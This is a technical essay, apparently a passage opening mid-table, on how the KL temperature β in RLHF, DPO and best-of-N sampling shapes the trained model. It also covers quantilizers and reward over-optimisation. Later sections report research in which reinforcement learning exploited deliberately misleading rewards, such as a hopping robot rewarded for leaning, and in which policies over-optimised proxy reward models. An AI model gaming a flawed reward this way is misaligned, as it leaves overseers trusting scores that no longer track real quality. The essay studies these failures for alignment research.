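| 55% | 1.2 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 7.6 | 58 |
| 73% | 2.7 | 148 | 22,000 |
| 90% | 9 | 59,000 | 3.5 billion |

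Even a 55% preference, which a small group of labellers could produce by chance, multiplies the odds by more than seven at β = 0.1.

The factors also depend on how consistent the labellers were. Suppose careful labellers pick the better of two replies 90% of the time and hurried labellers 70%. At β = 0.2, the careful labellers' data multiply the odds by 59,000 and the hurried labellers' data by 69, although the replies are the same. In *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, Kruzhilov (2026) expresses the β in the DPO loss as the KL coefficient divided by a noise scale for the labellers. The loss depends only on this ratio, and the standard derivation sets the noise scale to 1.

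In DPO, β also affects the size of each training step. If training has widened a pair's log-probability margin by Δ, the loss gradient with respect to Δ has size βσ(−βΔ), so a very small β produces very small updates. Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate. The KL from the prior was 0.54 nats per token at β = 0.01 and 0.83 at β = 0.002, but at still smaller values of β the model barely moved, even though its target was further from the prior.

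Kruzhilov explains this by assuming that training on a pair effectively stops once the gradient falls below some tolerance τ. The margin then ends at

Δ = (1/β) log(β/τ − 1)

which is zero at β = 2τ and largest at about β = 4.6τ. AdamW, an optimiser that rescales its updates, hides much of the effect until β is very small. The loss curve doesn't reveal the problem either, because the loss depends only on the product βΔ, and runs with nearly identical losses can differ several-fold in KL. A developer who wants to know how far a DPO run has moved from the prior has to measure the KL directly.

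### Success rates

For a verifiable reward, β converts directly into a success rate. Let A be the probability that a sample from the prior passes the check and μ the probability that a sample from the target does. The tilt adds 1/β to the log-odds of success, as *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026) states. Dymetman solves this for the inverse temperature λ = 1/β and gives the KL divergence of the target from the prior:

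λ = log[μ/(1 − μ)] + log[(1 − A)/A]

KL = μ log(μ/A) + (1 − μ) log[(1 − μ)/(1 − A)]

The table applies these formulas to four priors.

| Prior's success rate | β for a 90% target | KL (nats) | β for a 99% target | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.110 | 5.89 | 0.087 | 6.78 |
| 1% | 0.147 | 3.82 | 0.109 | 4.50 |
| 10% | 0.228 | 1.76 | 0.147 | 2.22 |
| 50% | 0.455 | 0.37 | 0.218 | 0.64 |

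If 90% of the prior's outputs already pass, a 90% target needs no tilt, so β is infinite. Dymetman therefore argues that "90% of outputs should pass" is a clearer specification than any value of β, and that comparing different base models at the same β mixes up the strength of the base model with the success rate the designer asked for.

The useful range of β is narrow. Even with a prior that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, the target at β = 0.05 fails about twice in a million. Lowering β from 0.05 to 0.001 therefore barely changes the target, though it may make training more prone to the collapse that Dymetman warns of.

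A training set usually contains both easy and hard prompts, and a single β gives them different success rates. At β = 0.228, the tilt multiplies the odds of success by 81. This raises a 50% success rate to 98.8%, but raises 1% only to 45% and 0.1% only to 7.5%.

Dymetman suggests estimating A from a batch of the prior's samples and then computing β from the desired μ. A developer could do this separately for each prompt, but should treat μ as a minimum. Otherwise, if the prior already passes a prompt 95% of the time, a 90% target gives a negative λ, which lowers the model's pass rate.

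### How much reward does a nat buy?

Learned rewards take many values, so a success rate no longer describes the target. Suppose instead that the rewards of the prior's replies follow a Gaussian distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. The tilt multiplies the density at reward r by exp(r/β), which gives

exp(−(r − m)²/(2s²) + r/β)

Completing the square in the exponent turns this into a Gaussian with the same standard deviation s and mean m + s²/β. The average reward therefore rises by s²/β. The KL divergence between two Gaussians with equal variance is the squared distance between their means divided by 2s², which here is s²/(2β²). This is also the KL between the two distributions over texts, because the tilt does not change the relative odds of texts with the same reward. Eliminating β gives

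reward gain = s × √(2 KL)

With s = 1, a β of 1 raises the average reward by one unit at a KL of 0.5 nats, and a β of 0.5 raises it by two units at a KL of 2 nats. Doubling the gain quadruples the KL.

A simpler relationship holds for any reward distribution. The target maximises average reward minus β times the KL from the prior, so a small change in β changes the average reward by β times the change in KL. The temperature is therefore the reward gained per additional nat of KL, for small changes. At β = 0.5, moving 0.01 nats further from the prior raises the average reward by about 0.005.

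Bai and co-authors in 2022 and Gao and co-authors in 2023 found the square-root pattern in early RLHF experiments, where the measured reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL. Mroueh (2024) recounts these results in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* and proves a limit on the gain. If the prior's rewards have tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation s, no distribution can gain more than s√(2 KL) at a given KL, whatever algorithm trains it. When the rewards are Gaussian, the tilt reaches this limit exactly.

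The Gaussian assumption fails when rewards have a maximum. With a pass-or-fail reward and a prior that passes with probability A, the gain can't exceed 1 − A and the KL can't exceed −log A, however small β becomes. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) shows that for rewards between 0 and R, the gain is at most R√(KL/2). By that limit, going from 10% to 90% success takes a KL of at least 1.28 nats, while the exact value is 1.76 nats.

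Heavier tails cause the opposite error. If rewards under the prior follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, raising the mean reward by g requires a KL divergence from the prior of g − log(1 + g) nats. A gain of 10 therefore requires 7.6 nats, compared with 50 in the Gaussian case. But Z is infinite for any β of 1 or less, so no target distribution exists at those temperatures. Real replies have limited length and finite rewards, which keeps Z finite, but with a heavy tail a small β can still move most of the target's probability onto a few outliers.

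Developers can check whether rewards are Gaussian only within the range they have sampled. On average, the best of 1,000 replies scores about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. At β = 0.1s, the formula puts the target's average reward 10 standard deviations above the prior's mean, with a KL divergence of 50 nats from the prior. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that estimating Z would then take about 10⁴⁰ samples. Developers therefore cannot know what the prior's replies look like that far out, or whether there are any.

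### Estimating the KL before training

A designer can estimate the KL for a proposed β without assuming any particular reward distribution. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, analyse a method that needs only samples from the prior and their rewards. Draw N replies, give each a weight proportional to exp(r/β), and scale the weights so that they add up to 1. The estimate is

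log N + Σ wᵢ log wᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of reply i. Equal weights give an estimate of zero. If one reply takes all the weight, the estimate is log N, its highest possible value.

The estimate provably converges to the true KL as N grows, and on average it can't exceed the true KL by as much as log 2 = 0.69 nats. But it can be far too low when N is small. With 1,000 samples it can't exceed 6.9 nats, so a result close to that suggests the true KL may be much larger.

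Phan and colleagues also show why the reward's range is a poor substitute for such an estimate. For rewards between 0 and R, the KL is below R/β. In a toy case with eight possible outputs, they changed only which outputs earned high rewards, keeping the prior, β and the reward range fixed, so the bound stayed the same. The KL was small when the high-reward outputs were already likely under the prior and much larger when they were rare.

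### Best-of-N

Many developers use best-of-N sampling, which selects replies without any training. The model writes N replies to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. If scores never tie, the chosen reply outscores a fresh sample from the prior N/(N + 1) of the time, which is 80% for N = 4. People may not prefer the reply that the reward model scores higher.

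The KL divergence of best-of-N from the prior is

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

Mroueh shows that, under fairly weak assumptions, this formula is an upper bound on the KL, and that it is exact when each reply has a distinct reward and the rewards are continuous. Researchers had long treated it as exact for every reward. The formula gives 2.0 nats for 19 samples. The table matches several values of N to the Gaussian tilt with the same KL, and gives β and the gains in units of s.

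| N | KL (nats) | β of the matching tilt | Gain from best-of-N | Gain from the tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 19 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1.84 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 0.37 | 2.51 | 2.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.29 | 3.24 | 3.44 |

Best-of-N achieves more than 90% of the tilt's gain in each row. Small temperatures tilt the prior strongly. At β = 0.1s, a Gaussian tilt has a KL divergence of 50 nats from the prior, and a best-of-N sampler would need N of about 10²² to reach the same divergence.

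### When does best-of-N match the tilt?

Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the rewards, while the tilt also uses their sizes, so the two usually differ. For a reply whose reward r is at quantile u under the prior, best-of-N multiplies the reply's probability by N × u^(N−1), and the tilt multiplies it by exp(r/β)/Z. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) prove in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* that, when there are no ties, these factors are equal for every reply only if r = b + β(N − 1) log u for some constant b. The rewards must therefore have a maximum b, and b − r must follow an exponential distribution with mean β(N − 1), which a real reward model would satisfy only by coincidence.

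Pass-or-fail rewards, which often tie, are an exception. If the sampler breaks ties at random, best-of-N preserves the relative odds among passing replies and among failing ones, so it is exactly a tilt at some β. If 10% of the prior's replies pass, best-of-22 passes 90% of the time and matches a β of about 0.23. Its KL from the prior is 1.8 nats, while the formula for continuous rewards gives 2.1.

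Balasundaram and Rameshwar also study long texts in which each token depends on a limited stretch of earlier tokens and the reward is a sum of local scores. If N grows exponentially with length, the KL per token between best-of-N and the tilt goes to zero, though the total KL may stay above zero. But the required N soon becomes impractical. A text of 1,000 tokens needs about 22,000 samples at 0.01 nats per token, and about 10⁴³ at 0.1 nats per token.

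Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, approximate the tilt more closely than ordinary best-of-N by making the number of samples random. Their best-of-Poisson method draws a number from a Poisson distribution, adds 1, and takes the best of that many replies. For uniformly distributed rewards, its KL is at most 0.007 nats above that of the tilt with the same average reward. Ordinary best-of-10 is already within 0.005 nats by the same measure, so the improvement matters mainly for small N. The Poisson method's parameter is also continuous, so it can be adjusted more finely than N.

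Khalaf and colleagues say that assuming uniform rewards loses little generality because developers can convert any continuous reward to quantiles. The assumption does lose little for best-of-N, since the conversion preserves the ranking. But tilting by the quantile can give a very different target distribution from tilting by the original reward.

Soft best-of-N draws N replies and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(r/β). As β goes to 0 it becomes ordinary best-of-N, and as β grows it becomes a plain sample from the prior. Phan and colleagues show that its distribution converges to the tilt for the original reward as N grows, and that it is never further from the prior than the tilt is. Its KL from the prior is also at most log N, or 2.8 nats for 16 samples, however low β is.

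### Stating the outcome and solving for the tilt

Instead of choosing β and then working out its effects, a designer can state the desired outcome and solve for the tilt. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, do this with moment constraints, which fix the average values of chosen features. For example, a feature φ(y) might be 1 if a biography is about a woman and 0 otherwise, and the designer might require it to average 0.5. Among all the distributions that meet the constraints, the target is the one with the smallest KL divergence from the prior. With k features, it has the form

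p*(y) ∝ p0(y) exp(λ₁φ₁(y) + … + λₖφₖ(y))

This is the usual tilt with a separate inverse temperature λ for each feature. To find the λ values, Khalifa and colleagues draw a large batch of texts from the prior and weight each one by the exponential factor. They then adjust the λ values by gradient descent, without training the language model, until the weighted feature averages match the required ones.

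The prior was GPT-2, a small and now very old model, fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies. Only 7.4% of the biographies it wrote were about women. Dymetman's formulas give λ = 2.53, or β = 0.40, for reaching 50%, which puts the target distribution at a KL divergence of 0.65 nats from the prior. A smaller β would raise the share above 50%, and as β went to 0 the model would write only about women. The 50% requirement determines β here, whereas in ordinary RLHF β is a compromise between reward and distance from the prior. Some requirements, such as reducing the share of sports biographies from 19.5% to 10%, need a negative λ.

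Khalifa and colleagues trained a model to approximate the target, and the share of biographies about women rose to about 36%. In a second experiment, they set four requirements at once.

| Biographies about | Before | Required | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 1.5% | 40% | 20% |
| Art | 10% | 40% | 32% |
| Business | 10.9% | 10% | 10.2% |
| Sports | 19.5% | 10% | 11.9% |

The shortfalls were largest for the features the prior produced least often. The target itself closely meets the requirements, so most of the shortfall must come from training. A designer who had chosen β by hand and seen 36% could not have known whether to lower β or train longer.

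More sampling can close some of the gap between a trained model and its target. Kruszewski, Rozen and Dymetman (2023) used *disco*, their software library for this approach, to define a target in which every GPT-2 text contains the word "amazing". Their best trained model included the word in 57% of its texts and was 1.47 nats from the target. Adding a rejection step that kept one sample in ten raised the share to 100% and reduced the distance to 0.08 nats.

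The library also handles models that respond to prompts, but it applies each requirement to the average over prompts, with the same λ for every prompt. Suppose half the prompts ask for a story about a nurse and half for one about an engineer, and the prior makes the nurse a woman 95% of the time and the engineer a woman 5% of the time. The average is already 50%, so a requirement of 50% women gives λ = 0 and the target is the same as the prior. A designer who wants balance within each profession has to impose a separate requirement for each.

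## What does the temperature say about how far the reward is trusted?

If a designer requires a certain share of biographies to be about women, that share determines the tilt, but few designers can name a required share for honesty or good advice. Instead, they have a learned reward that they trust to some degree, and β sets how easily it overrides the prior. A designer can treat that reward as evidence, as a score that may be wrong, or as a record of how people's preferences divide. Each view gives β a different meaning and often a different value.

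### The reward as evidence

In the earlier example, the reward is the log-probability that a reader finds a text inoffensive, so Bayes' rule fixes β at 1. The update tripled the odds of one text relative to another. At β = 0.1, it would multiply them by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. Bayes' rule gives that factor when ten independent readers all approve the text, so a designer who sets β = 0.1 with only one reader's verdict counts the same evidence ten times.

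A β of 0.1 can still be correct if the designer wants text that ten readers in a row would accept, or if the reward is the average of ten independent log-likelihoods, since the total evidence is then ten times the reward.

A pass-or-fail check also fits this view. Suppose 99% of the replies that pass are correct and 1% of those that fail are correct. Conditioning the prior on correctness multiplies the odds of a passing reply against a failing one by 99, so β = 1/log 99 ≈ 0.22. Choosing β = 0.1 implies a passing reply is about 22,000 times as likely to be correct as a failing one. That ratio is believable for a formal proof checker, but not for a handful of software tests.

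Some developers add a temperature even when the reward is a real log-likelihood. *From Label Priors to Task Evidence* (2026) describes a method for selecting frames from long videos. Its reward is the log-probability a multimodal model gives the answer after seeing the chosen frames. The exact posterior has β = 1, but the method leaves β adjustable to control the penalty's strength and make training more stable. The choice of β therefore depends partly on training needs, and not only on how far the reward is trusted as evidence.

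### Why a learned reward is rarely a likelihood

A Bradley-Terry reward describes comparisons between replies, so exp(r(y)) alone is not the probability of any event. But if y is compared with a fixed reply that is far better, the probability that y wins is nearly proportional to exp(r(y)). Tilting the prior at β = 1 is therefore nearly the same as conditioning it on y beating that far better reply.

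A win over an ordinary rival is much weaker evidence. Against a rival with reward 0, a reply with reward 2 wins 88% of comparisons and a reply with reward 0 wins 50%, a ratio of 1.8. The tilt at β = 1 multiplies the odds of the first reply relative to the second by 7.4.

The reward is also only an estimate of what people want. Korbak and colleagues note that adversarial examples can fool reward models and that many projects recruited labellers only in the United States or only in the United States and Southeast Asia. Labellers agreed with the researchers running the study 77% of the time in one project and 63% in another.

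### Updating beliefs without a likelihood

Statisticians face a similar problem when they want to learn one quantity, such as a median, without modelling everything about the data. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, replace the likelihood with a loss l(θ, x), which measures how badly a candidate value θ fits an observation x. For a median, the loss can be the distance between them. The updated belief is

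new belief in θ ∝ prior belief in θ × exp(−w l(θ, x))

where w is a positive weight. With −l as the reward and w = 1/β, this is the tilt.

They justify this form by requiring coherence, which means that updating on one observation and then another gives the same result as updating on both at once. They prove that coherence requires the penalty for moving away from the prior to be the KL divergence. For a language model, coherence means that tilting for helpfulness and then for honesty gives the same target as tilting once by the sum of the two rewards.

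So the tilt is justified even when exp(r) is not a likelihood, but coherence doesn't determine w. Doubling the loss doesn't change which θ fits best, but it makes the updated distribution more concentrated. The theory sets w to 1 only when the loss is the negative log-likelihood of a model, and the update is then ordinary Bayes.

Bissiri and colleagues suggest several ways to choose w. One that suits language models well is to set w from a judgement of how far a single comparison should shift the odds. Suppose two replies differ by 2 in reward, and the designer decides that this should multiply their odds by 50. Then β = 2/log 50 = 0.51. A second judgement can test the first. If the designer also thinks a gap of 0.5 should multiply the odds by 10, the implied β is 0.22. No single temperature satisfies both judgements, so the reward itself needs rescaling.

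### Lowering the weight when the model is wrong

A likelihood can deserve less than full weight even when it looks correct. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) demonstrated this with simulated data in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. Each data point depended on a coin flip. On heads, x was random and y was pure noise around zero, while on tails both were exactly zero. The statistical model included the correct curve, the flat line y = 0, but wrongly assumed the same amount of noise everywhere.

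Ordinary Bayesian updating put most of its probability on increasingly complex curves as the data grew, and it predicted badly. Raising the likelihood to a power η below 1 fixed this. Statisticians call η the learning rate, but it is unrelated to the step size used in training. In one example with 100 data points, η was about 0.4, which corresponds to β = 2.5.

Grünwald and van Ommen's SafeBayes method chooses η from the data. For each candidate η, it goes through the points in order, updates on those already seen, and measures how badly curves drawn from the updated belief predict the next point. It then selects the η with the smallest total loss. They cautioned that nobody yet knew how often real data cause such failures.

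A simpler case shows why the weight should fall. If a model sets the variance of measurements to 1 but the true variance is 4, each measurement carries a quarter of the assumed information, so the right η is 0.25, or β = 4.

Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, tested SafeBayes and three other methods for choosing the learning rate η. They checked how often each method's intervals (95% intervals, for example) contained the true value. The method that tunes η to achieve the stated coverage was the most reliable, but in some examples the model was so wrong that no method succeeded. This limit applies to rewards too, because β can rescale a reward but can't correct its ranking of replies.

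Studies closer to language models also find that the best β depends on the reward's accuracy. In the simplified two-answer case from *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, sources that make independent errors should each be weighted in proportion to the mean of their log-odds for the correct answer divided by the variance. If the prior and the reward both have mean log-odds of 1 nat, with variances of 2 and 8, the reward should get a quarter of the prior's weight, so β = 4. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) finds, in a mathematical model of using an imperfect reward to choose among samples, that the best temperature rises as the reward departs from the true objective.

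Corrections for overstated evidence raise β above 1, so doubts of this kind cannot justify the common DPO setting of 0.1.

### The reward as a score that may be wrong

Another interpretation of β concerns the size of the errors that a designer wants to guard against. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, proved that the KL-penalised objective is equivalent to a game against an imaginary opponent who alters the reward. The opponent sees the model's distribution π and subtracts Δ(y) from the reward of each text, where a negative Δ(y) adds reward. With β as the temperature (they use the inverse), the opponent must satisfy

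Σ p0(y) exp(Δ(y)/β) ≤ 1

The opponent's most damaging choice is Δ(y) = β log[π(y)/p0(y)], which lowers the reward for texts that π makes more likely than the prior does and raises it for texts that π makes less likely. Substituting it into the constraint gives Σ π(y) = 1, so the opponent uses the whole allowance. The average reward lost under π is β KL(π, p0), which is the penalty in the training objective. The tilted target p* is therefore the model with the highest guaranteed reward.

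For example, suppose A and B are the only possible answers, each with prior probability one half, and A has reward 1 and B has reward 0. The table shows the average reward each model is certain to keep, whatever the opponent does.

| Model | Guaranteed reward at β = 1 | Guaranteed reward at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| A half the time | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always A | 0.31 | 0.93 |
| Tilted target | 0.62 | 0.93 |

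At β = 1, the target gives A 73% of the time. The opponent takes 0.38 from A's reward and adds 0.62 to B's, which leaves both at 0.62, so shifting probability towards either answer would not raise the expected reward. At β = 0.1, the opponent can take only 0.07 from A's reward, so hedging has almost no value and the target gives A 99.995% of the time.

No single term in the constraint can exceed 1, so the opponent can lower a text's reward by at most β log(1/p0(y)). This limit is 0.69β for an answer with prior probability one half and 13.8β for a text with prior probability one in a million. For the rarer text, the target guards against a reward error of up to 1.4 units at β = 0.1, but only 0.14 units at β = 0.01.

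The constraint also prevents the opponent from lowering the prior's average reward. A designer who relies on this guarantee therefore assumes that the reward is about right on average for text from the prior, and that large overestimates occur only on text that is unlikely under the prior. This assumption is reasonable when labellers compared samples from the same model that supplies the prior, but harder to defend when a reward model trained on chat replies scores text from a base model.

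The result is an identity that holds at every β, so it can't show that any particular value is right. A designer still has to estimate how large the reward's errors are.

### The reward as a record of preferences

For some questions, disagreement among labellers is not an error. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. The decision may depend on whether customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80, so a model that always gives the majority's choice would mislead the chain.

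A preference-matching model gives each reply a probability proportional to exp(r(y)), so its odds between any two replies equal the labellers' odds. By the odds rule, the tilt produces such a model when the prior is uniform and β = 1. The table shows what happens to a 70/30 preference for A over B under other choices of prior and β.

| Prior for A and B | β | Target for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 1 | 70/30 |
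| 50/50 | 0.1 | about 4,800 to 1 |
| 20/80 | 1 | about 37/63 |
| 20/80 | 0.1 | about 1,200 to 1 |

The majority flips in the third row, even though the reward represents the labellers' preferences perfectly. Xiao and colleagues call this algorithmic bias, because better preference data would not remove it. They call the extreme case, in which a minority view almost disappears, preference collapse.

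Lowering β can't correct the prior's influence in general. A β of 0.38 would restore the 70/30 split for a 20/80 prior, but the same β would turn 70/30 into 90/10 on a question with an even prior.

A uniform prior over all strings is impractical because almost all of them are gibberish. When Xiao and colleagues trained the small OPT-1.3B model with the preference-matching objective, its perplexity, which measures how unpredictable the text is per token, was about 2,300, compared with 7 after ordinary RLHF. Their practical version uses the prior to test whether a reply is plausible. It drops the prior's probabilities for replies that score above a threshold under the reference model and keeps the usual KL penalty for the rest.

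With Llama 2 7B at β = 1, this reduced the average divergence between the model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57. The divergence was still large, and replies became more than twice as long.

Even a model that matches people's preferences between texts perfectly may not match their opinions. Suppose 70% of people prefer coffee and 30% prefer tea, but the model has ten equally good ways to recommend coffee and twenty to recommend tea. If each text's probability is proportional to exp(r(y)), the model recommends coffee only 54% of the time. To represent opinions, a designer has to define the target over answers, grouping all the wordings of each answer together.

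### Should a model mirror a vote?

If 30% of labellers mistakenly prefer "112" as the answer to 17 × 6, the model should not give that answer 30% of the time. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) points out that many applications need only the best reply, and shows that a reward model can finish learning which reply is best while the full distribution is still changing. The model therefore doesn't need to match the whole distribution when a question has one right answer.

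Xiao and colleagues accept this limit and require matching only where the answer depends on opinion or preference. Such questions may have no best reply, and a small β makes the model give the majority's preferred reply almost every time, even when the majority is modest.

A single reply can also respect a minority by reporting that about 70% of people prefer A and explaining why others prefer B. This tells each user more than a random draw from the two opinions. If labellers prefer that balanced reply, a small β would make it more common. Matching the vote proportions matters most when people use many samples from a model to estimate what a population thinks, or when answers are too short to include both views.

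We also can't tell from the labels why people disagreed. A 70/30 split can mean that 70% of people firmly prefer A, or that everyone prefers A but 30% of the choices went to B through carelessness. With β = 1 and a uniform prior, the target reproduces the split whether it comes from carelessness or from a real difference in values.

### What a designer must believe to defend a temperature

The different aims lead to different temperatures, even on a single question. Suppose the labellers prefer A to B by 70 to 30, the reward reflects this correctly, and the prior favours B by 80 to 20.

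| Aim | β | Target for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Combine the prior and reward as independent evidence | 1 | 37/63 |
| Reproduce the labellers' split | 0.38 | 70/30 |
| Guard against A's reward being 0.5 too high | 0.31 | 79/21 |
| Guard against A's reward being 2 too high | 1.24 | 33/67 |

The evidence and representation views both lead to β = 1 when the prior is uniform, but for different reasons. Someone combining evidence accepts the odds of a 20/80 prior because they believe it contains information about which answer is better, while someone representing opinions regards those odds as a distortion.

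All of these values are right only if the reward is on the labellers' scale. Xiao and colleagues note that reward models often overfit, and that dividing their scores by β can make them more accurate. Suppose a reward model predicts that labellers will prefer a reply 90% of the time, but new labellers choose it only 70% of the time. The model's rewards for the two replies then differ by 2.20 instead of 0.85, and dividing by β = 2.6 corrects this. A developer can estimate this correction from comparisons held out of training, before making any other choice about β.

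A designer who defends β = 0.1 as a use of evidence must believe that the evidence is ten times as strong as the reward indicates, perhaps because the reward is an average of ten independent judgements. If the errors in those judgements have a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to only 1.8 independent judgements by the SLOP formula, which supports a β of about 0.55.

If the prior's preferences seem exaggerated, tempering the prior addresses this more directly than choosing a small β. Raising the 20/80 prior to the power 0.1 and keeping β = 1 gives a target of 67/33, or about 2 to 1, whereas keeping the prior and setting β = 0.1 gives 1,200 to 1. Both reduce the prior's influence relative to the reward's, but the small β also makes the target far more concentrated.

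A small β is easiest to defend when a question has a best answer and the reward reliably ranks it first. The designer then needs to trust the ranking, especially among the highest-scoring replies, but not the exact size of the gaps between scores. For contested questions, a β near 1 is easier to defend, provided the prior does not already favour one side. Each prompt has its own target, so a designer can use both settings in one model, but must then decide which questions are contested.

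## How much protection does the prior give against a flawed reward?

A designer who can't estimate the reward's errors can still rely on the prior to some extent, because the tilt limits how much more likely any text can become. If all rewards lie within a range R, no factor exp(r/β) is more than exp(R/β) times another. Z is the average of these factors under the prior, so it is at least as large as the smallest of them. Therefore

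p*(y) ≤ exp(R/β) × p0(y)

for every text y. Now suppose that each text does some amount of harm, which the reward may miss entirely. The target's expected harm is then at most exp(R/β) times the prior's.

The table applies this to rewards between 0 and 1 and a prior that produces a disastrous reply one time in a million. In the worst case, the disastrous replies score 1 and all others score 0.

| β | Largest possible increase in a text's probability | Disastrous replies in the worst case |
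|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 2.7 in a million |
| 0.2 | 148 times | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 times | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | 485 million times | 99.8% |

The guarantee is useful at β = 1 but gives little protection at β = 0.1. Learned rewards can also span much more than one unit. If the scores span 4 units, the limit at β = 0.1 is about 2 × 10¹⁷.

Harmful replies usually gain less probability than the worst case allows, because they compete with ordinary replies that also score well. If 10% of the prior's replies pass a pass-or-fail check, Z is at least 0.1 × exp(1/β), so no reply can become more than ten times as likely as it was under the prior, however small β is. The protection therefore depends heavily on what share of the prior's replies earn a high reward.

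### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) designed a method with a built-in limit of this kind. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents it as an alternative to systems that maximise a score missing something their operators care about. Its example is a stock-trading system that doesn't account for whether it causes a market crash.

A q-quantilizer ranks the prior's outputs by reward and samples from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. Each output becomes at most 1/q times as likely as under the prior, so expected harm is at most 1/q times the prior's, or ten times when q = 0.1. For a pass-or-fail reward, the filtered prior, which keeps only passing outputs, is a quantilizer whose q is the prior's success rate.

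A quantilizer's KL divergence from the prior is log(1/q), so it can be compared with the tilt at equal KL divergence. The table compares them at 2 nats, assuming Gaussian rewards with standard deviation s.

| Method | Gain in average reward | Largest increase in a text's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.135 | 1.61s | 7.4 times |
| Best-of-19 | 1.84s | 19 times |
| Tilt, β = 0.5s | 2.00s | No limit |

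The tilt gains the most measured reward by favouring extreme scores. A reply that scores 5 standard deviations above the mean becomes about 3,000 times as likely under the tilt and 7.4 times as likely under the quantilizer. If extreme scores are often errors, the quantilizer's lower gain may be worth accepting.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes when this guarantee is the best available. Suppose the reward never understates quality but can overstate it by any amount, and that the overstatement averages at most k under the prior. Then a quantilizer's average true quality is at least its average reward minus k/q, and no other strategy has a better guarantee than a quantilizer with the best choice of q.

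For Gaussian rewards and k = 0.05s, the guaranteed gain is 0.70s at q = 0.5 and 1.26s at q = 0.1. At q = 0.01 it is −2.3s, so the quantilizer could do worse than the prior. A designer who knew k could therefore calculate how hard to optimise, but k is difficult to measure when rare disasters account for most of it. If the reward can also understate quality without limit, copying the prior is the only option with any guarantee.

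Carey tested quantilizers on three simple games with deliberately misleading rewards. One of them rewarded a simulated hopping robot for leaning forward instead of moving forward. Reinforcement learning exploited the wrong reward in all three games and got lower true scores than the quantilizers. But the quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation of the human demonstrations only in the hopping game, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those two, the pinball game, was the only game that met the theorem's conditions. The trained quantilizers only approximated the ideal ones, so the guarantee did not strictly apply to them.

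### What happens as the measured reward climbs

These guarantees describe worst cases. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens in ordinary training, using GPT-3 models that are now very old. Human labels were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the "gold" reward instead. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, optimised language models against the proxies, and checked the results with the gold model.

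The gold reward first rose and then fell, even as the proxy reward kept rising. This is reward over-optimisation. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two formulas fitted the gold reward's gain well:

best-of-N: d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

Here a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. The gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b) for best-of-N and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. Larger proxies had a smaller b, which moves the peak further from the prior. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it still held at 60,000.

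Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the model moving towards text unlike the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy that has learned to favour longer answers may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent Gaussian noise, selecting for a high proxy score still raises the gold reward, though by less than the proxy score rises.

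"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used no KL penalty in most of its runs. When the penalty was varied, it raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence from the starting model but brought no measurable improvement in the gold reward. A stronger penalty made training settle earlier, with much the same effect as early stopping. The paper warns that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds, the penalty strength β protected against over-optimisation only by determining the stopping point.

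A KL that is safe with one method may not be safe with another. Both improving and damaging the gold reward took far more KL with reinforcement learning than with best-of-N. DPO also shows over-optimisation, although it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the gold measure and found that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted DPO-style methods. Correcting for reply length did not remove the effect and may have made it worse.

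### How many nats can the preference data support?

Gao and colleagues found that more labels helped but had no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simplified model. Each possible reply has an independent Gaussian gold reward with standard deviation σ, a fraction p of all replies is relevant to a given prompt, and the designer has M pairwise comparisons. With a KL budget of K nats, the gain in gold reward can't exceed

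σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

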